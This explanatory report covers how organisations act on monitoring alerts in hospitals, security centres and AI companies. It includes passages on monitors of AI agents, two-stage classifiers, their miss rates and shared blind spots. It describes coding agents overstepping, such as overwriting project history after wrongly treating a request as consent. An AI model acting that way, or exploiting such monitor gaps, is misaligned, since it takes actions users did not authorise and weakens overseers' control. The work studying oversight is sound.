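# How organisations act on AI monitoring outputs

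## What it means to act on a monitoring output

Hospitals and AI companies both use software that monitors for problems and alerts a person when it finds signs of one. On a hospital ward, the software might repeatedly estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert a nurse when the estimate is too high. At an AI company, it might scan chatbot conversations for signs that a user is planning an attack, or scan the logs of the company's own AI models for signs of sabotage. A *monitoring output* is any score, alert or report that an automated system produces about a patient, a user or an AI model it monitors.

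An AI monitoring output can help a patient only if someone sees it, believes it, and has the authority and means to act on it. Each of these conditions goes unmet in some cases, so even a very accurate system can help almost no one.

### AI that watches people, and systems that watch AI

Most of the evidence concerns AI that monitors people, and most of that evidence comes from hospitals. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals outside the federal system reported using predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Hospitals most often used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would change.

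AI companies watch their users in a similar way. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated tools flag an account or a conversation, which trained reviewers then read in context. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation.

Systems that monitor AI are newer. They matter mainly because of *agents*, AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. AI companies now use agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. A separate AI model, the monitor, reviews transcripts of the agent's actions and flags anything suspicious, then human reviewers decide whether it is concerning and what to do. "Offline" means this review happens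 after the agent has acted. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for monitoring that follows the agent as it works and either stops it or brings in a person, especially when the agent's actions are high-stakes or hard to undo.

A patient has no reason to hide from a sepsis score, but a user planning violence has a reason to hide from monitoring, and a model whose aims differ from its developer's might have one too.

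### The vocabulary

*Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (Hong, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in 13 Florida primary care clinics that illustrates many monitoring terms. A model uses 57 facts about a patient's background, prescriptions, diagnoses and past care to calculate a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely a bad event is, in this case an opioid overdose within three months. The *threshold* is the score above which the system sends an alert. Hong and colleagues set it at the 92.5th percentile of the scores in their training data. An *alert* is a message sent to a person because a score or rule crossed a threshold.

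This alert appears when a clinician signs an opioid prescription for a high-scoring patient. If the patient's record shows no recent order for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, the alert proposes one. It is an *interruptive alert*, meaning that the clinician has to answer it before going on. The tool as a whole is *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice while they work.

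*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a system flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. The person receiving the alerts, though, mostly experiences the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real case. Hong and colleagues expect that about 1 in 333 flagged patients may overdose within three months, a PPV of roughly 0.3%. The baseline is 1 in 2,600, so flagged patients have nearly eight times the usual risk, but more than 99% of them will not overdose in that time. This rate of false alarms seems tolerable when the recommended action is a naloxone prescription, but it would be much harder to defend if the alert recommended cutting off someone's pain medication.

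To *override* an alert is to dismiss it without doing what it recommends, rightly or wrongly. One of the preset override reasons in the Florida tool is that the patient already has naloxone, which is a good reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found that the share of overrides raters judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. A high override rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether clinicians are careless or the alert is bad.

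*Alert fatigue* is a decline in appropriate responses caused by exposure to many alerts, especially false or repeated ones. Definitions differ, and *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites one that begins "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert", which would also count a doctor who has sensibly learned to skip a useless alert as fatigued. The problem also occurs outside medicine. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a handbook chapter for the engineers who keep the company's services running, warns that people who get too many urgent alerts start to skim or ignore them, sometimes including the real ones.

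*Escalation* means passing an alert to someone with more expertise or authority. An *action threshold* is the bar a reviewed case must meet before the organisation takes a given action, and it can be far higher than the threshold that triggers the alert. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. In June 2025 the company detected, reviewed and banned the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. It did not tell the police at the time because, according to its letter to a Canadian minister, the case did not meet that threshold.

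*Decision rights* are the rules on who may order an action, such as stopping a training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model). *Adoption* is the process by which a tool comes into regular use, as distinct from being bought or switched on. The Florida clinics had an older naloxone alert running in their records system, but clinicians found it inaccurate and too frequent, and adoption stayed low. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice.

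### From signal to result

Hospital researchers have long thought of acting on a monitoring output as a chain of steps. *In-hospital cardiac arrest* (Smith, 2010) proposed a "chain of prevention" for patients whose condition is worsening: staff education, monitoring, recognition, the call for help and the response. *Assessing Technology Success and Failure* (Coiera, 2019) gives a version for health information systems in general: a user interacts with the system, receives information, changes a decision, alters the patient's care and so changes the outcome. Coiera warns that a good result at one step may not carry over to the next.

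For an alert it helps to cut the chain more finely:

1. The monitoring covers the case. A monitor cannot flag a transcript that it never receives.
2. The system detects the case, which usually means that a score crosses the threshold.
3. The alert reaches a person.
4. That person notices it.
5. They believe it.
6. They are entitled to act, or can quickly find someone who is.
7. They act in time.
8. The action helps.

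Delivering a flag to a human reviewer is not always trivial. AI companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the sort of harm a misbehaving model might do. GovAI points out that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. Outsiders can therefore judge the second step, flagging, but have to guess at the third, delivery.

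*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as observing a system against a benchmark, and intervening as acting when monitoring reveals a risk. To intervene, people must understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also say that oversight must be somebody's explicit job, and they worry most about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

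A response to a monitoring output can fail because it comes too late. Many hospitals have rapid response teams, specialists who come to the bedside when a patient deteriorates. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* counts a late call to the team as a failure, as well as no call at all. Offline monitoring of AI agents is late by design, because reviewers read about an action after it has happened. They can still limit the damage or prevent a repeat.

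Monitoring outputs seem to work better when fewer steps separate them from action. The scoping review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found that the tools with a demonstrated clinical benefit had outputs that led directly to one specific action, which a clinician could take with little further deliberation. Colonoscopy tools, for example, mark a suspicious spot on the screen during the examination. Results were more variable for sepsis predictions, which clinicians must interpret and escalate through a team. The review found verified measures of workflow or process in only 13 records (4.7%), so for most tools nobody has documented the steps between output and outcome.

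### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose 100 patients are going to deteriorate. The system flags 80% of them. Staff see 70% of those alerts in time, believe 60% of those they see, and give the right treatment after 75% of those they believe. For simplicity, assume also that coverage, delivery and entitlement never fail and that the right treatment always works.

| Scenario | Calculation | Patients who benefit |
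|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 | 25.2 |
| Detection rises to 90% | 100 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 | 28.4 |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 × 1.00 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.75 | 31.5 |
| Belief rises to 90% | 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.75 | 37.8 |

About 25 patients benefit from the system, even though its detection rate is 80%. Raising detection to 90% brings the number to about 28, while raising belief from 60% to 90% brings it to about 38. The difference is smaller for equal increases, since raising belief by only 10 points, to 70%, would bring the number to 29.4. But detection has less room to improve, and even a perfect detector would help fewer than 32 patients if the later steps stayed the same.

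The starting figure is sound because each rate is a share of the cases that got through the step before, but the other rows assume that one rate can change while the rest stay the same, which rarely happens. The easiest way to detect more cases is to lower the threshold, but this also flags more harmless cases, and staff who see more false alarms believe fewer alerts. If raising detection to 90% lowered the belief rate from 60% to 50%, only 23.6 patients would benefit, fewer than at the start. The gain disappears once the belief rate falls below about 53%. The newly detected patients are also likely to have milder signs than the rest, which makes alerts about them harder to believe.

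Calling this a "benefit" also assumes that nobody would have treated these patients without the alert. Some will have looked ill enough for a nurse to call the doctor anyway. For Coiera, information that changes neither a decision nor an outcome has no value, however correct it is. Coiera also accepts that earlier steps affect the value of later ones in ways that no known formula captures, and so recommends measuring each step afresh.

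In Coiera's own case, the largest loss in the chain came between deciding to act and acting. Cardiac rehabilitation teams received computerised reports on the quality of their care. Out of 1,000 indicator readings, 614 showed poor performance. The teams chose 379 of those to work on and addressed 31, and outcomes did not change. Coiera concludes that a better tool would not have changed the result, whereas more resources and leadership might have. These were periodic reports on groups of patients, so the percentages don't transfer to alerts about individuals, such as sepsis alarms, but the failure to carry out decisions might.

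### Opened, acknowledged, acted on, improved

When an organisation reports that staff "responded" to its alerts, it could mean that staff opened them, acknowledged them, or did what they recommended, or that patients did better. Each of these can happen without the others.

Opening an alert is the easiest action to count, but it is separate from what the clinician does next. *Real time remote symptom monitoring during chemotherapy for cancer* reports a trial in which patients sent in their symptoms from home and clinicians viewed 85.1% of the most urgent alerts within the 30-minute target. Urgent alerts most often led to self-care advice (48.0%), and 35.0% led to a referral to an acute cancer service.

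*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked doctors' responses to one alert, from its appearance to the signing of orders. The alert appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. The doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it, so an acknowledgement rate would not have shown whether doctors acted on the recommendation. Out of 1,243 alerts, doctors overrode 59.6% and deferred 14.6%. Accepting an alert only placed an order in a basket, where it still needed a signature. Doctors placed an order for the recommended blood test after 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of all alerts led to a signed order for the test.

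The alert was more effective than it looks from those figures. In the randomised trial behind the study, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received an action in line with its advice, against 34.6% under usual care, and their blood pressure improved by more. The most likely explanation is that doctors read the alert, closed it and acted later by another route. Their most common reasons for overriding it were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The click record also overstated action at times. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake, and one patient found a medicine on their list that they had never taken.

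Some researchers require more than a click to count an alert as acted on. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts a response only if the clinician did something other than acknowledge, defer or dismiss the alert. But opening a set of suggested orders still qualifies, and Samal and colleagues found that most orders placed from their alert went unsigned.

AI companies publish less than this about their own agents. GovAI asks them to report what share of model outputs they monitor, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human review, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Those figures would cover the process up to escalation, but not what the company then did about the agent or whether that prevented any harm.

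## Alert volume and alert fatigue

Monitoring systems mostly look for rare events, so even accurate systems produce mostly false alerts. The effect on the people who receive the alerts is harder to establish. They dismiss most alerts, but many of those dismissals are correct, and researchers have rarely measured whether people's responses get worse over time.

### Why accurate systems produce mostly false alerts

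The PPV of an alert depends on the system's sensitivity and specificity, and also on *prevalence*, the share of monitored cases that are real:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients who set off a true alert. The bottom line adds the share who set off a false one.

A hypothetical hospital scores 10,000 patients, 2% of whom will develop a dangerous condition. With a sensitivity of 80%, the system flags 160 of the 200 affected patients. With a specificity of 90%, it also flags a tenth of the other 9,800, which makes 980 false alerts. Of the 1,140 alerts, 160 are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14%. If a nurse takes ten minutes to review each alert, the total is 190 staff hours, or about 71 minutes per correctly flagged patient. That workload is manageable over a year, but completing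 it in a single week would take nearly five full-time nurses.

Catching more of the real cases would barely change the PPV. Perfect sensitivity would raise it to 17%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 62%. Assuming that "90% specificity" means 90% of the alerts are right is known as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) identifies the low base rate of real attacks as a main cause of alert fatigue in computer security.

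The problem is worse for AI developers, because they monitor more cases and serious ones are presumably much rarer. Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts, 100 of which contain something serious. A monitor with 90% sensitivity would flag 90 of them. If its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 0.1%, it would also raise about 10,000 false alerts. The PPV would be about 0.9%, so reviewers would read about 112 transcripts for every serious one. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the alerts would take about 1,680 hours.

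### Adding a second filter

A common answer is to put a slower, more careful filter behind the first. Suppose this filter keeps 90% of the true alerts it receives and 1% of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Serious cases missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 | about 1,680 hours |
| Two filters | 81 | about 100 | 45% | 19 | about 30 hours |

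The second filter nearly doubles the number of missed cases, but it is still worth using if a company could never have read all 10,000 alerts. Without it, reviewers with time to read 2,000 alerts, chosen at random, would find about 18 of the serious cases. With it, they would read 181 alerts and find 81 of the serious cases.

This depends on the second filter removing 99% of the false alerts that reach it. Those alerts include harmless transcripts that look bad, such as one from an authorised security test, and the second filter may misclassify them for the same reasons as the first. If the filters share enough errors that the second keeps 10% of the false alerts, about 1,000 remain and the PPV falls to 7.5%.

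Shared misses, by contrast, do no extra harm when a case has to pass both filters to reach a reviewer. If the second filter would miss only cases that the first had already missed, all 90 would get through. Shared misses do harm when a company runs a second monitor as a backup to catch what the first one missed, because two monitors with the same blind spots are little better than one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage filter in a real product. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Auto mode, launched in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), hands most of those decisions to a classifier. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags.

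The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions. Adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The slower stage therefore kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true ones, fairly close to the invented filter above. The miss rate is imprecise because 17% of 52 is only about nine cases.

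The two stages read the same input and differ only in their final instruction, so they probably share errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

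The best-known hospital example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis.

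Even the true alerts were often redundant because clinicians had already started treatment. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

Epic's own analysis had been more favourable, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a research team member saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Results also varied between hospitals. Researchers usually summarise the performance of such models by the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical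 Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations of the first version.

Those figures are now out of date for many hospitals, because Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis and a different type of model, which each hospital trains on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

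| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

At the same sensitivity, the old version's PPV was between 7% and 14%, so the new version is clearly better. Even so, at least 74% of the encounters the new version flagged at each site were false alarms. The table also shows that PPV depends heavily on prevalence. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but its PPV was lower there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

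The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts. The study may also overstate the model's performance, because the alerts were live and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

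### How often clinicians override alerts

Researchers have studied overrides most closely for drug-interaction alerts, which warn a prescriber that two drugs may be dangerous together. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found that physicians overrode 90% of these alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital, because override rates varied with the hospital and alert system. In the 2024 analysis, chance explained almost none of the variation between studies.

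It is even harder to say how many of these overrides were mistakes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* breaks the figures down by type of alert. Across studies, raters judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, 44% to 89% of dose overrides, and 0% to 95% of drug interaction overrides. Raters within a study mostly agreed, so the spread must come largely from differences between studies, either in the alerts or in the criteria for an appropriate override.

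Clinicians' stated reasons are little help because clinicians often choose "will monitor", which may be a real plan or just the quickest way to close the window.

A very high override rate is sometimes about right. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90%, in most cases correctly. The same article describes more worrying findings from a study of over 611,000 allergy alerts at two US hospitals. The override rate rose to around 88% over ten years, and clinicians overrode up to 74% of the alerts that had strong clinical grounds for warning of a serious reaction.

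### Overload or distrust?

One explanation for high override rates is that clinicians get more alerts than they can think about, so they dismiss good and bad ones alike. Another is that they learn a certain alert rarely tells them anything useful and stop reading it. Reducing the demands on clinicians' attention would help with overload, but addressing distrust requires better alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for signs of overload in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). Each year, a clinician typically received more than 4,000 care reminders, for things like vaccines and diabetes tests, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts.

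A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. It fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, which suggests that sheer workload was not the cause.

Ancker and colleagues count repeated reminders as part of overload because clinicians have to clear them. Distrust explains the finding at least as well, because a reminder adds little once a doctor has already considered it for that patient. Doctors who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for doctors who had accepted it. Those who overrode it again seem to have been sticking to their earlier judgement, although a doctor who dismisses every reminder would leave a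 similar record.

There is also some evidence that people respond less to an alert the longer it is in use. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues found no such pattern in their own data, but they could test only six new reminders, too few to rule out the effect. Response declined after an early peak for only one of the six, the flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients had their vaccinations elsewhere as the season went on.

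In the nine studies of family doctors that *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed, doctors said that there were too many alerts and that they doubted the alerts' accuracy and relevance. A few hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* distrusted alerts but felt little overload. They said that useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them.

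Distrust seems to explain more of the overall override rate than overload does, though overload may explain why responses get worse when several alerts arrive at once. Even reasonable distrust can cause harm. A doctor who has seen hundreds of pointless allergy warnings has good reason to skip the next one, but that warning may be about a real danger.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Override rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, but researchers often use them, or the number of alerts, as a proxy for fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition precise enough to tell whether fatigue was present. They found one such definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve of the reviews reported alert numbers and ten reported override rates, but only three reported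 whether the overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues show how blaming overrides on alert fatigue can lead a hospital to the wrong remedy. In one study of outpatient care, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. We would expect fatigued clinicians to dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. These clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions in particular, perhaps because of how the alerts looked. If so, making the alerts more selective might help less than making the danger clearer, and it could hide real interactions.

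Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences. An override can be an appropriate response, so a doctor who correctly dismisses useless alerts would not count as fatigued. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure.

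It would also be hard to use, because someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate, which takes far longer than counting clicks. The baseline is also a problem. Hospitals add new alerts to hundreds of old ones, so clinicians may already be ignoring pop-ups when a new one is introduced. Their response would then start low and stay low, and the measure would show no fatigue.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

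People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that these supervisors have to oversee the agent while doing their own work, and that it produces material faster than they can review. The supervisors repeatedly approve prompts to keep the agent going, and eventually stop paying attention to what they approve.

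Published approval rates are very high. Around the launch of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with overrides, a high rate alone is little evidence of alert fatigue, since most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them. Users were also more critical of more substantial requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

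A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is close to the measure Ray and colleagues propose, which is a fall in correct responses from a baseline. Fatigue built up during the session may not explain the whole fall, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. It also cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even at the start. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", or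 they may not have cared much about a test project that wasn't theirs.

In the same figures, testers were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. This suggests that a human approving routine prompts is unlikely to catch what an automated check misses.

Anthropic ran this comparison to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how a careful engineer would do on a system they are responsible for. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still too large for those differences to explain easily.

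### Security centres and production systems

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have perhaps the worst ratio of false to true alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. The comparable figure for flagged encounters in the newer sepsis model's validation was roughly one in four to eight. Analysts cannot investigate 10,000 alerts to find one attack, so centres have to filter them.

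Analysts cope much as hospital staff do. They write rules that suppress whole categories of alerts, skim for those labelled severe and rely heavily on their tools' severity scores. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this leaves blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. They define alert fatigue more broadly than Ray and colleagues do, as too many false positives, too many uninvestigated alerts, or a drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift, with each centre setting its own limits. A centre could therefore count as fatigued because its detection software is poor, even if its analysts are as accurate as ever.

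Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools for screening security alerts. Only a small share had evidence from working security centres, and most of the rest used public benchmark data or simulations. A filter that removes false alerts from a benchmark may do worse on a real network, where normal activity keeps changing.

Engineers who monitor machine-learning systems in production have a related problem, since they often run many automated checks at once. If a team checks 200 properties of a model's input data each day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team can expect two false alerts a day. Google's warning that engineers start to skim urgent alerts applies here too, but it is practitioners' advice and doesn't measure how often these engineers miss a real fault.

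### Cutting the number of alerts

The simplest remedy is to retire alerts that nobody finds useful. In a children's hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86% after the hospital dropped irrelevant alerts. The 2024 meta-analysis of drug-interaction alerts also found high override rates even after adjustments had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

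The risk of retiring an alert depends on how much good it does, and drug-interaction alerts may not do much. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found no significant reduction in the interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent. Because an average can include a few alerts that matter a great deal, this result supports removing selected alerts more than switching them all off.

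Raising the threshold also cuts volume, but the system then misses more affected patients. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients chooses a higher threshold, which lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60% and raises specificity from 90% to 96%. Staff now get 512 alerts instead of 1,140, and the PPV rises from 14% to 23%, but the system misses 80 affected patients instead of 40. If staff used to respond properly to half of the true alerts, they helped 80 patients. They must now respond properly to two-thirds of the true alerts to help as many. A hospital that raises its threshold should check whether its staff become that much more responsive.

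Tiering keeps the alerts but lets only the most dangerous ones interrupt the clinician. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that hospitals commonly sort drug-interaction alerts by severity or clinical relevance, or use a patient's own data, such as laboratory results, to decide whether an alert applies. People may stop looking at the lower tiers altogether and so miss real cases whose severity was labelled too low, as happens when security analysts skim by severity.

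Suppressing every repeat would remove many alerts, including some that clinicians want. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that Ancker and colleagues studied, but clinicians who had accepted a reminder once went on to accept nearly half of its repeats. For sepsis, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours. It greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the positive predictive value (PPV) low. Such a rule could also hide a later decline, because a nurse may rightly dismiss an alert at noon about a patient who becomes seriously ill at three. A hospital could reduce that risk by allowing a new alert whenever the patient's score rises sharply.

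If an organisation does not reduce the volume of alerts, its users may do so themselves, less carefully. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic presents auto mode as a large improvement for these people. But it concedes that auto mode's classifier, which has a 17% miss rate, is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

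Each of these remedies discards some real cases, and spot checks are unlikely to show how many. In the example with 10 million transcripts, the second filter discards about 9,900 alerts, nine of which are real. A reviewer who reads 500 of the discarded alerts at random has about a 37% chance of finding at least one of the nine. Planting known cases, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, is a more practical way to estimate the miss rate, provided that the planted cases resemble real ones.

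## When, where and how an alert appears

After an organisation has cut its alerts to a useful number, it still has to decide how to deliver the remaining ones. The same warning can be a pop-up, an icon in a patient's record, an email or a line on a list. It can describe a danger or offer a ready-made order. In some trials these choices changed the response to an alert severalfold, although decision support as a whole usually has a modest effect.

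Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials of decision support built into electronic health records. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical control group, 39% of patients received that care, so this gain would bring the figure to about 45%. Results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points. Patients' health changed much less, with a median gain of 0.3 points in the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints such as controlled blood pressure.

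### Features associated with success

The obvious next step is to ask what the successful systems had in common. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials and checked each system for 15 features that earlier writers had recommended. About two-thirds of the systems (68%) significantly improved clinical practice. Four features predicted success even after allowing for the others:

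- The system gave its advice automatically, as part of clinicians' usual work.
- The advice came at the time and place of the decision.
- The system recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient.
- A computer generated the advice.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 (94%) succeeded, compared with a little under half of the others.

The analysis behind that finding is fragile. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, point out that Kawamoto and colleagues tested 15 features on a dataset with only 23 failures. Roshanov and colleagues' rule of thumb is about ten failures per feature, so the data could support a test of two features, and a reliable test of all 15 would have needed about 460 trials. They then analysed 162 trials and limited their main analysis to six features. Neither automatic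 delivery nor delivery at the time of care predicted success.

Both analyses compare systems that different hospitals built for different purposes, so a feature may look effective because better-run hospitals tend to use it. Roshanov and colleagues could not assess leadership, user training or ease of use, and they counted any statistically significant improvement as a success, however small.

Kwan and colleagues had similar trouble linking design features to larger gains. Two features went with larger gains when they examined each alone, but they kept neither in their final model. They kept only whether the trial took place in children's care and whether few patients had been getting the recommended care to begin with, and even those two factors left most of the variation unexplained. The associations are therefore better as a source of ideas than as proof. Experiments that change one design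 choice and hold the rest fixed are more convincing, but few exist.

### Timing within the task

A well-timed alert reaches someone who is already thinking about the case and can still easily change course. Kawamoto and colleagues found that 75% of systems that gave clinicians advice automatically succeeded, while none did when clinicians had to ask for it. Systems that gave advice at the time and place of the decision had a success rate 48 percentage points higher than the rest, but the uncertainty range ran from almost zero to 70 points.

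*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes Infer, a static analysis tool, which looks for bugs in code without running it. At first, Infer ran every night on all of Facebook's Android code and produced a list of issues. Its team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

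The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a code change for review, and to post its findings as comments on that change. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

Facebook's developers were not surprised, for two main reasons. The first is the effort of switching tasks. A developer who gets a bug report while working on something else has to stop and work out again how the reported code works, whereas a developer in a code review already has the code in mind. The second is relevance. A bug on the nightly list might have nothing to do with the work of the person who received it, and whoever caused it might have left the company. A comment on a developer's own change is much more likely to concern them. The comment could miss the review if it took an hour to arrive, so the team aims for Infer to finish within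 15 to 20 minutes.

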